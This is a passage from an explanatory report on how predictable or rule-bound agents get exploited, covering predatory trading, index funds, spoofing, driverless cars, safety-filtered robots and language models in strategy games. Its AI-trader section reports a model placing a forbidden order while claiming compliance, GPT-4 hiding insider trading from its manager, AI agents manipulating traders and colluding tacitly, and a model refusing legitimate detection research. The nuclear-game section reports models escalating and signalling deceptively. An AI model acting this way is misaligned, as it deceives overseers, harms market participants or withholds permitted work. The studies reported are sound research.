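The fund fitted the model well. Its positions were large compared with what others could readily buy, and its own banks and brokers were best placed to trade against it because they knew some of what it held. Its bets had looked safe because the two sides of each one normally moved together. But when a fund is forced to close such a bet, its own trades can drive the two prices apart, because selling what it owns lowers one price and buying back what it sold short raises the other.

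The evidence that rivals preyed on the fund is mixed. Business Week reported that Goldman Sachs and other firms sold the same assets as the fund in 1998, but this is an allegation. A more specific 2002 study by Cai, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite, found that traders on the floor of a Chicago exchange exploited their knowledge of the fund's short positions in Treasury bond futures. A short position is a bet that a price will fall, and closing it means buying, so the traders could profit by buying before the fund did.

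Many other firms had made similar bets and had their own risk limits. Some would have had to sell that autumn even if they had never heard of Long-Term Capital Management, and their selling would have looked much the same in the price data.

In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue in which a group of banks put about $3.6 billion into the fund. In the model, a rescue works by removing the need to sell. If neither trader in the example is in difficulty, both buy up to their limit of 10 and the price rises to 120. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that a forced sale could have caused large losses for the fund's creditors and others in the market. The banks had a common interest in preventing the sale, because even a bank that stood to gain by selling ahead of the fund could have lost money on its loans and on similar bets.

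### What index funds pay

Index funds are rarely in distress, but other traders can predict their trades. When a company joins an index, the funds that track the index must buy the company's shares, and most do so on the day the change takes effect. Other traders can buy the shares as soon as the change is announced and sell them to the funds later.

*The index premium and its hidden cost for index funds* (Petajisto, 2011) measured price changes between the announcement of index changes and their effective dates, using data from 1990 to 2005.

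| | S&P 500 | Russell 2000 (smaller companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price change of added shares | +8.8% | +4.7% |
| Average price change of removed shares | -15.1% | -4.6% |
| Lowest estimate of the yearly cost to a fund | 0.21% to 0.28% | 0.38% to 0.77% |

The yearly cost to a fund is much smaller than the price changes because only a small part of an index changes each year. Suppose a fund puts 3 per cent of its money into newly added shares after they have risen by 8.8 per cent. If the whole rise later disappears, the fund loses about 0.24 per cent of its value. Investors seldom notice because the index also adds the shares at the higher price, so the fund still matches its index even though both do worse than they could have.

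Newer estimates suggest smaller price changes, although they measure different things. Klug and Wilke (2023) found that shares joining the main Russell indices gained 0.92 to 2.08 per cent and shares leaving them lost 0.09 to 0.80 per cent. Financial Advisor's *Brace for the Most Expensive Manic Minutes of the Trading Year* reports a study that put the cost of such trades at 0.67 per cent of their value, against 0.24 per cent for other institutions' trades. A fund that traded a tenth of its holdings this way each year would lose about 0.07 per cent of its value.

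Swedroe, in *The Hidden Costs of Index Replication*, describes research on a much shorter period, the last ten seconds or so of trading on the day an index changed. Between 2019 and 2023, shares added to the index rose 0.09 per cent relative to other shares in those seconds, then fell 0.13 per cent by the next morning. On such days, trading volume in the Russell 2000 was 120 times that of the month before.

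Index funds may still be paying as much as before, despite the smaller numbers. Russell's rules depend only on the market value of companies, so a careful trader can often work out the changes before the announcement. Klug and Wilke found that about 20 per cent of actively managed funds bought or sold the right shares early, and that investors who did so earned higher returns. If more traders do this, more of the price rise happens before the announcement. Petajisto's method would miss that part of the rise, but the index fund would still pay the higher price.

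Exploitation causes only part of the cost. A group of funds that needs to buy a large block of shares on one day would push the price up even if nobody had expected the purchase. People who bought early also supply some of the shares the funds need, which could make the final price lower than it would otherwise have been.

An index fund could avoid some of the cost by trading on a different day, but its returns would then differ from the index's. Investors accept the rule because it makes the fund cheap to run and easy to check. When Vanguard moved its emerging markets fund to a new index, it kept the exact timing of its trades secret to protect the fund from traders who might buy first.

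### When announcing a trade makes it cheaper

Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, argued that some traders should announce their orders in advance. They found that this typically lowers the announcer's trading costs.

Announcing a large sale in advance can get the seller a better price, for two reasons. The first is that buyers are wary of anyone who suddenly wants to sell a lot, since the seller may know something bad. If buyers think there is an even chance that the seller knows of a problem that makes the asset worth $4 less, they will want a discount of about $2. They don't need that discount if the seller can show that it is selling only because its schedule requires it. The second reason is that an announcement gives buyers time to prepare, so more of them are there when the sale begins.

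The United States Oil Fund provided a good test. It tracks the price of crude oil by holding futures, which are contracts to buy oil at a set price in a later month. Before its contracts expire, it has to sell them and buy ones for a later month, a trade known as a roll. It published the dates of its monthly rolls, and anyone could work out their size. By early 2009 it held more than $4.2 billion, equivalent to over 90 million barrels. It tried to trade in the two minutes that set the day's official price, and its orders were often larger than the whole market's volume then.

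The fund's shares did worse than the oil price, and some people blamed speculators. One trader told The Wall Street Journal that trading against the fund was "like taking candy from a baby". Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2016), in *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades*, examined order and account records and found no evidence that other traders systematically used predatory strategies.

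The gap between buying and selling prices was narrower on roll days than on other days, more orders were waiting near the best prices, and more accounts were supplying them. In the twelve rolls from March 2008 to February 2009 covered by a 2015 draft by Bessembinder and colleagues, some traders sold the expiring contract the day before the roll and bought it back while the fund was selling. This spread the fund's sale over a longer period and, according to the draft's model, got the fund a better price. The draft attributes most of the fund's poor performance to the cost of storing oil, which is reflected in the prices of later contracts.

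Each roll still cost the fund an average of about 0.25 per cent, or 3 per cent a year, because prices moved against it beforehand. That is several times Petajisto's lowest estimates for index funds, mainly because the oil fund replaced its whole portfolio every month. Narrow spreads mostly help people with small orders, since a very large order moves the price even when spreads are narrow.

Nobody knows what the fund would have paid if it had kept its dates secret. Research on other commodity funds is mixed. Bessembinder and colleagues cite Mou (2011), which found that traders could earn significant profits by acting before the scheduled rolls of a large commodity index, and Stoll and Whaley (2010), which found little or no effect on prices.

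### What decides whether rivals help or prey

Forced selling pushes the price down less when there are more predators. Brunnermeier and Pedersen compared markets with the same total wealth and shareholdings, in which a third of the traders had to sell. With two predators, the price fell from 116 to 110 before settling at about 113.3. With six, it fell only to 112.5, and with eighteen to about 113.1. Each predator wants to buy back before the others do, so they start buying sooner when there are more of them.

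The effect of announcing a forced sale also depends on how much the other traders can buy. If they have enough spare capacity to buy everything the seller must sell, they start buying at once and the price rises, so the announcement helps the seller. But Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that traders will not keep enough money idle for this to happen every time, because idle money earns a return only when there is a shortage of buyers.

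How fast the price recovers after a large order also matters. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the price stays down until the large traders buy again. In the oil market, the temporary effect of an order disappeared almost entirely within one minute for the expiring contract and within three minutes for the next one. Bessembinder and colleagues show that when prices recover quickly enough, even a single rival does best by buying while the other trader sells.

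In both models, competition among rivals does not help a forced seller if prices do not recover at all. Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that the seller loses money to its rivals in this case, even if there are infinitely many of them. Bessembinder and colleagues found that competition among rivals leaves the seller better off than it would be with no rivals, except when price effects are entirely permanent.

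A large fund that trades on a schedule in a busy market can therefore publish that schedule without much harm. But a hedge fund has good reason to hide its limit if it must sell an asset few people trade to a handful of dealers who also hold it. The dealers may also suspect that the fund is selling because the asset is bad, and a fund in trouble will struggle to persuade them otherwise.

### Fake orders

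Spoofing exploits the predictable behaviour of honest traders. Most exchanges keep a limit order book, a public list of the prices and quantities at which people have offered to buy or sell. A trader who sees many more buyers than sellers may reasonably expect the price to rise. American law forbids spoofing, which is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020).

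Suppose the best offer to buy a share is $10.00, and a spoofer wants to sell 1,000 shares. He places very large orders to buy at slightly lower prices, where they probably won't go through. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their own offers to $10.04. He sells to them and cancels his fake orders, making $40 more than he would have at $10.00. The price soon falls back to $10.00, leaving the buyers with a loss.

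The ban on spoofing keeps honest traders from making money with fake orders, but most of the damage comes from other people's fake orders. If everyone spoofed, nobody could learn anything from the order book, and spoofing would stop working. Traders as a group therefore do better if they all obey the ban, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) compared a simulated trader that spoofed with an honest version of the same trader. The market also contained 1,000 traders who relied on their own estimates of value and 10 fast traders who tried to predict prices from the order book. Over 1,160 simulated days, spoofing hurt the fast traders, and larger fake orders hurt them more, up to a limit.

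An obvious defence is to ignore the order book. Wang and Wellman built a simulated market to test whether traders would do that, and *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) developed it further. Some traders in the simulation learn from the order book, while others ignore it and so cannot be fooled. The researchers ran the market with many combinations of the two types and looked for equilibria.

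Without a spoofer, traders usually profited from learning from the order book, which also made prices more accurate and increased the traders' total gains. Adding a spoofer moved prices in the direction the spoofer wanted. Some traders then did better by ignoring the book, but in equilibrium others kept using it, so the spoofer could still mislead them. The traders' total gains fell, though the book remained useful.

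### Hiding part of the order book

In *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman proposed that exchanges hide the buy and sell orders closest to the current price. Spoofers like to place fake orders just behind the best price, where they look serious but are unlikely to be filled. Hidden orders can't mislead other traders, so the spoofer has to use prices further away, where an order is less convincing.

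Hiding orders also deprives honest traders of useful information, so it helps only in markets where spoofing does more harm than the loss of that information. The 2021 study tested spoofers who placed trial orders to discover the hidden prices, and found that the effort and risk outweighed their gains. It also tested traders who ignored the part of the order book where fake orders were most likely, or who corrected their estimates for the bias that spoofing causes.

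How much a market needs such protection depends on how busy it is. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that spoofing earned much less, and harmed others less, when the market had plenty of real orders.

### What enforcement adds

Hiding orders reduces what a spoofer can gain, while enforcement raises what he can expect to lose. Spoofing pays if

gain from one attempt > chance of punishment × size of the penalty

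If each attempt earns $40 and regulators punish one attempt in 10,000, the penalty has to be above $400,000 to make spoofing unprofitable. Punishing twice as many attempts would have the same effect as doubling the penalty.

Actual penalties have been heavy. Michael Coscia made about $1.4 million from spoofing in under three months in 2011. He was the first person an American jury convicted of the offence, and he received a three-year prison sentence. In 2020 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders in metals and government bond markets. A spoofer's chance of being caught is harder to estimate, because nobody can count the cases that regulators missed.

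Misleading orders are difficult to detect because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. A market maker, who continually offers both to buy and to sell, has to replace those offers whenever the price moves. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested several detection methods in a simulated market. An automated search found trading patterns that benefited from misleading orders without triggering a set of simple rules, though the patterns lost money overall. A detector trained on similar patterns caught all of them, but it also raised false alarms in 15 of 100 sessions by an honest market maker. It would probably do worse against methods unlike those it was trained on.

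Preventive limits have a similar drawback. A rule that limited the share of their orders that traders could cancel cut the same market maker's trading by about 9 per cent. Stricter enforcement can therefore place a new burden on the honest traders it is supposed to protect.

Proving intent is another problem, especially with software. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) showed that a trading program can learn to manipulate the order book without anyone intending it to. Each order may be innocent by itself, because the manipulation comes only from the sequence. A law that depends on the trader's intent is hard to apply to such a program.

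### AI traders under compliance rules

Some brokers now let AI agents place and cancel orders for customers. The most direct way to test how compliance rules affect these agents would be to put compliant and noncompliant agents in the same market and compare their profits. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this, but several have tested parts of the question.

Nandi and colleagues measured what a single AI trader lost by following the rules. They gave two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, ordinary trading jobs in 1,680 simulated sessions. In some sessions a program checked each order and could reject it, and in some the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. The only violations were accidental trades between two of the model's own orders, which can make a market look more active than it is.

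With neither the checks nor the reminder, Sonnet made this mistake in 10 of 30 sessions as a market maker. The reminder alone reduced that to 2 of 30, with no clear loss of business. The checks prevented every such trade, but cut the amount that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15 per cent. Most of the rejections came from a limit on how many different prices it could quote at once, so a better choice of rules might have avoided much of that reduction. Haiku rarely made the mistake even without the reminder, which only made it trade less.

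Sonnet lost 15 per cent of its trades, but its profit may not have fallen by the same proportion. In the same simulator, a cap on order size cut one scripted market maker's volume by 31 per cent with no detectable change in profit. The other orders in the market came from a fixed program, so no rival could learn Sonnet's limits and exploit them.

The researchers also asked Sonnet to look for ways around the detection rules, so that they could test the rules. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. The researchers had a legitimate purpose, like the network defenders whose requests AI models turned down. The refusals did not stop the researchers, because their automated search needed no AI model.

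An AI trader may break rules that are written into its instructions. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models under rules such as limits on short selling and bans on reselling shares the same day. A program rejected 8.9 per cent of the orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5 per cent of those from Claude Fable and 18.9 per cent of those from Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Astra's figure is low partly because it traded cautiously, placing no orders in about 42 per cent of sessions. All three models had more orders rejected when instructed to trade aggressively. In an earlier trial, a DeepSeek model noted that a price was outside the permitted range, placed the order anyway, and stated that it complied with the rules.

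Prices in that study followed a fixed path whatever the models did, so again there was no opponent. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real contest. It put ten AI agents into one market, some instructed to act as manipulators and others as gullible small investors. In four of the eight runs, a program screened every agent's transactions and could block them. The manipulators could still plan together and promote a worthless token to the others, because the program judged each transaction separately and did not screen messages. But each run screened either every agent or none, so the study cannot show whether a screened agent loses to an unscreened one.

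The best hint comes from an experiment that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes. A trading program that could post messages on a simulated social network learned to mislead another trader who bought and sold according to the mood there. Its profit was about 50 per cent higher than it was without manipulation, but the other trader could not adapt. A real opponent would probably stop trusting the posts after a while.

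The same survey covers a test in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, received an illegal insider tip while under pressure to make money. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. The strongest instruction not to trade illegally reduced such trades almost to zero, so a firm that gave this instruction would mostly have obeyed the law but given up the profit from the tip.

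AI traders may also weaken the protection that a forced seller gets from competition among predators. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews simulations in which trading programs learned to keep their profits above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing. A compliance rule against price-fixing agreements would not catch this. If the two predators in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example learned to hold off buying until the forced sale was over, the price would fall to 100 instead of 110, as it does with a single predator.

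## Robots that must not collide

People on the street know that a driverless car must not hit them, so a pedestrian who is sure it will stop can step in front of it and make it wait.

### The crosswalk game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken. On most streets pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because they would be hurt much more in a collision and the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. A driverless car is never drunk or distracted, and it follows the law, so pedestrians can expect it to give way.

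Suppose stepping out saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and he would give up 10 million seconds, about four months, to avoid being hit. He gains by stepping out only if the car's chance of failing to stop is below one in a million. A human driver who fails to stop once in 10,000 times is far too dangerous for him, but a good driverless car may not be.

The pedestrian must still leave the car enough room to brake, as Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) states explicitly. If he does, he saves time by delaying the car's passengers. The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016) quotes Millard-Ball comparing the passenger's experience to a drive along a street full of unsupervised five-year-olds. Cities might respond with fences and fines for jaywalking, or reserve their centres for people on foot. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians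 Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a third possibility, in which people keep driving themselves because driverless cars are too slow.

### Drivers who cut in, and a man with traffic cones

The best measurements so far are of how other drivers behave around driverless cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from the cars of Waymo, a driverless taxi company. It compares 706 cases in which a human driver changed lanes just ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 in which one did so ahead of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained among cases at similar speeds. However, gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of a Waymo.

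Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo's caution, or they may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably. Alhuraish and colleagues think the speed of the cars cutting in points to exploitation. The median car cutting in was going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo behind it, compared with 3.8 km/h for cars cutting in front of human drivers, but a car that is pulling away needs less room. The recordings come from a dataset Waymo released by 2021, so they show how people treated its older, more cautious cars. A passenger in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) similarly complained of a robotaxi that other cars "dare to cut in front of it".

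Some people exploit this limit for reasons other than saving time. Since Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026, a man has stopped his car in front of its taxis, put traffic cones around them to trap them, and thrown eggs at them. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) gives Waymo's count of at least 30 attacks and a cleaning bill of about $2,000. His car belongs to a fleet that drivers for Lyft, a rival taxi service, can lease. Prosecutors declined to charge him because they saw no damage, but *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they are looking for another legal way to stop him.

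A human taxi driver could get out and move the cones, but the Waymo stays put, so the man can exploit this limit whenever he likes for the price of a carton of eggs. Passengers can suffer the consequences too. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger who was stuck inside a Waymo while vandals attacked it.

Nobody seems to have measured how often pedestrians deliberately step out in front of driverless cars. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's fleet covers about 4 million miles a week, so pedestrians have not brought the cars to a standstill. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that the small delays will add up as more people learn that they can cross without consequence. That may yet happen. Millard-Ball was writing about streets full of driverless cars, but for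 now a pedestrian who steps out without looking is likely to step in front of a human driver.

Stepping out in front of a driverless car is not always safe. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old crossing mid-block near a school in Santa Monica, California, according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

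### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has made its cars give way less readily. The cars did not always stop for pedestrians even before the changes that people noticed in 2025. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that at the end of 2024 Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. Waymo said its cars might not stop if the cars beside them didn't. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

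By June 2025 the cars had also begun to roll forward before a pedestrian had quite finished crossing, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). In December a Waymo director, Chris Ludwick, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that a Waymo reaching a four-way stop at the same time as another car used to let the other car go first every time, but is now more likely to take its turn.

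The cars must still avoid collisions. Waymo mostly removed politeness that neither the law nor safety required, much as Petraeus removed restrictions that lower commanders had added in Afghanistan. But some of the new behaviour went beyond dropping unneeded politeness. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, and The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* connects the assertive driving with failures to stop for school buses. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road.

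Waymo estimates that through 2025 its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* finds this figure plausible. The estimate includes the years when the cars drove timidly, so it cannot show whether driving more assertively has made them more dangerous.

### A threat smaller than a collision

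A car might, without ever hitting anyone, discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of it. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a model in which a car and a pedestrian approach the same point and each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. In equilibrium, each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to, so the pedestrian can't count on the car to slow down.

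People also dislike a car coming very close, so the threat of a fright can make them wait, but a fright has to be more likely than a crash would need to be. If the pedestrian in the earlier example would give up at most 20 seconds to avoid a fright, the car must frighten him more than half the time for waiting to be the better choice.

Soni and Fox had 27 people each make 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and the pedestrians had to take small steps. Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the conflicts. They became more likely to yield as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts.

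The model fitted best when a collision counted as a loss of 3 seconds. Soni and Fox would expect people in real traffic to put it at millions of seconds, but few people would fear such a slow vehicle with a safety operator on board. The operator had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that protection. They behaved as Millard-Ball predicted, pushing ahead because they were sure the vehicle would stop. The experiment did not include a vehicle that always yields, so it cannot show how much the threat helped.

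### Two robots in a race

The two four-legged robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) are direct opponents, whereas pedestrians and cars both want to avoid a crash. The robots start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot that was moving towards the other faster is at fault, so a robot could win by getting its opponent to run into it.

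Engineers usually train a single policy, the program that chooses the robot's movements, both to win and to stay safe. Wu and colleagues argue that this tends to make the robot either too timid or too reckless, and that an opponent can exploit either flaw. They separated the two tasks with a safety filter, which overrides unsafe movements.

In the first stage of training, the robot learns only to stay safe. A simulated opponent tries to make it fall, leave the field or collide, and the robot learns a fallback policy for avoiding all three. A second program learns to estimate whether the robot could still stay safe after a given movement, whatever the opponent does.

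In the second stage, the robot learns to win with the filter on. The policy proposes a movement, and the filter lets it through if it appears safe. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest safe movement it can find, or uses the fallback policy if it finds none. The robot plays against current and earlier versions of the policies. It gets no description of the filter, but learns from experience which movements the filter will change. The same filter stays on in real matches.

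### What the theorem proves

Wu and colleagues call an action safe if the robot can still avoid every violation afterwards, whatever the opponent does. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and changes nothing else. They prove that if both robots have perfect filters and play an equilibrium of the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy, so their exploitability is zero as long as both keep to safe actions.

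The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a robot could do better by switching to another safe policy. The filter would not change that policy's actions, so the robot would gain just as much from the same switch in the filtered game. The original policies would then not have been in equilibrium in that game.

The theorem does not cover an opponent that takes unsafe actions. For example, a reckless sprint might beat a cautious robot 80 per cent of the time and end in a fall the other 20 per cent. If neither robot may try it, two equal robots break even. If only the opponent may, the filtered robot wins 20 games in 100 and loses 80, even though it plays perfectly within its limit. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as -1, it averages -0.6 per game. The constraint causes the whole loss, so better training would not reduce it.

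In this game, a failed sprint at least means defeat. If a robot that fell could get up and still win half of those games, the sprint would win 90 per cent of the time and the filtered robot's result would drop to -0.8. Many real opponents suffer little from their own recklessness, or other people suffer instead. The man in Denver, for example, has so far not been charged.

### What the simulations measured

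Wu and colleagues compared their method with four others, each of which discourages violations during training in a different way. They also tested each of the four with the same safety filter added after training. Besides the race, they ran a game in which one robot attacks a line and the other defends it. Each win rate below comes from 31,200 simulated games against the other methods.

| Training method | Race | Race, filter added later | Attack and defence | Attack and defence, filter added later |
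|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter first, then competition with it on | 76.5% | | 77.5% | |
| Game ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Fixed penalty for each violation | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Limit on violations, enforced at each update | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Limit on violations, enforced by an adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the race, adding the filter after training made all four methods safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In the attack and defence game, three of the four won less often with it. Wu and colleagues explain that these robots had never learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing movements that it had to override. The robots that trained with the filter won far more often under much the same limit. The others therefore fell short mostly because they played poorly within the limit,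 which training can correct.

Safety alone does not explain the difference. The robots trained with the filter avoided violations in 90.0 per cent of races. Those in the last row of the table, once they had the filter, did so in 91.5 per cent but won fewer than half their games. The theorem requires a perfect filter, but with the real one about one race in ten still included a violation.

Wu and colleagues estimated each method's exploitability from its results against the strongest opponent it faced in the race. Against their own method, that opponent's wins exceeded its losses by 0.11 per game on average, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 against the others. This probably understates the true exploitability, because the opponents came from a fixed group and none had trained to beat the filtered robot.

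The group included unfiltered robots, which the theorem does not cover. They committed violations in roughly 16 to 35 per cent of their races, and whenever one was at fault, the other side won. But these robots had been trained to avoid violations and were bad at it, so they are a weaker test than an opponent that has learned exactly when a risk is worth taking. Measuring how much the filter hurts a robot's performance would require such an opponent, trained as well as the filtered robot.

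### Ten rounds in each role against a human

Wu and colleagues also tested each method on real robots against a human opponent, with the robot attacking for ten rounds and defending for ten. The robot trained with the filter reached the line in seven of its attacks and held the human off in seven of its defences. The next best robot succeeded in five attacks and six defences. Chance could easily explain gaps that small over so few rounds, though some of the other robots did far worse.

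One robot committed no violations as a defender, but it walked passively across the field and never stopped the human. As an attacker, it committed a violation in every attack.

The human reached higher top speeds against the robot trained with the filter than against any other, so that robot's results do not seem to come from facing an easier opponent. The robot had also never trained against a human. But twenty rounds gave the human little chance to learn how the filter behaves, while people who live among driverless taxis can study them every day.

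## Language models that show restraint or keep promises

The robots in the race could not act against their safety filter, but a language model that shows restraint or keeps a promise is usually following a tendency learned in training, which may not persist when circumstances change. Opponents can still notice and exploit that tendency.

The best way to measure how much restraint or honesty disadvantages a model would be to run the same model with and without it against the same opponents. Most experiments instead compare models from different companies, which also differ in many other ways.

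### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

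The moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions in words, but Payne gave each move a number. Nuclear alerts and posturing start at 125, the use of battlefield nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850. All-out nuclear war is 1,000.

Some scenarios were open-ended and could last 40 turns, while others had a deadline. The results below exclude games in which a model played against itself.

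| | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently in games with a deadline than in open-ended ones. Its median peak move was 900 with a deadline and 175 without one, while Claude's was about 850 in both. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but it used them in every game with a deadline.

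There were just twelve games, but if GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen among them at random, all six would have been in deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

### How opponents read GPT-5.2's restraint

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" slightly more often than any other model's, but the resolve they found credible was its resolve to hold back. When it threatened to use nuclear weapons, it sometimes did less than it had threatened, and Claude concluded that it was facing "systematic bluffers".

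When the stakes were low, Claude built trust by matching its moves to its signals 84 per cent of the time, but at medium stakes 70 per cent of its moves were more aggressive than it had signalled. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but GPT-5.2 still held back and lost.

A larger nuclear arsenal did not help GPT-5.2, because its opponents did not expect it to use the weapons. It was like a driver in Chicken who is known to always swerve. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account for general readers, notes that opponents learned they could safely escalate further than GPT-5.2 would.

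The same reputation misled opponents in games with a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out. Claude took this as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking" and predicted no more than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright.

In another game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a large conventional attack on turn 19, reasoning that GPT-5.2 feared Gemini's superior arsenal. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. It publicly signalled the strikes that turn, so it was not lying, but Gemini had to choose its own move at the same time.

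Opponents expected GPT-5.2 to show restraint. This put it at a disadvantage in the open-ended games, where it was restrained, but helped it near a deadline, when it stopped holding back. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 meant to exploit its reputation or simply changed its behaviour when it was about to lose.

### A tendency, not a rule

GPT-5.2 had the same moves available as the other players, so its restraint was a tendency rather than a rule. Payne suspects the tendency came from training in which people rate a model's answers and reward harmless ones, but he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details.

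GPT-5.2 still showed some restraint under the deadlines. It tried to confine its nuclear strikes to military targets, and it never chose all-out war. It reached all-out war twice because the simulation included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's move with a more extreme one. In those games it had chosen 950, a final nuclear warning, and 725, the campaign of strikes. Only the model whose move was replaced was told that it was an accident.

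Claude never chose all-out war either, yet it won more games than any other model. Giving up the top of the escalation scale put it at little disadvantage because it used nearly everything below. GPT-5.2 usually stayed near the bottom, which was much easier for opponents to exploit.

The result was different when both sides showed restraint. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went above 125, although one side slowly lost territory. When Claude played against itself, it used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7.

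These results are weak evidence about how much an agent generally loses by showing restraint. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as a fight for a regime's survival, so the effect of a deadline is hard to separate from the effect of higher stakes. Every game also had a winner, even after a nuclear strike, which makes a last-minute attack look better than it would in real life. The companies have since replaced all three models.

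The study also did not impose a limit on one side. A direct test would replay the same scenarios with two copies of one model and forbid only one from using nuclear weapons.

### Cooperative models among hostile ones

Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had already seen cooperative models do badly in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which Payne calls catastrophic in hostile environments. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while Claude was more flexible.

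Under the payoffs in the earlier table, a player's score depends heavily on the opponent. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate get 30 each. Against an opponent who always defects, a player who always cooperates gets 0 and the opponent gets 50. A player who cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move gets 9 against the same opponent, who gets 14. Making cooperation conditional therefore avoids most of the loss against a defector without lowering the score against a cooperator, which is still 30.

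The tournaments compared whole models, so they do not isolate the effect of cooperativeness. Gemini may have been better than OpenAI's models at other parts of the game too.

### Promises in Diplomacy

Keeping a promise is another form of restraint, because it rules out moves that may later look advantageous. Researchers often study promise-keeping with Diplomacy, a board game about seven European powers. Players negotiate in private, then submit their orders at the same time, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

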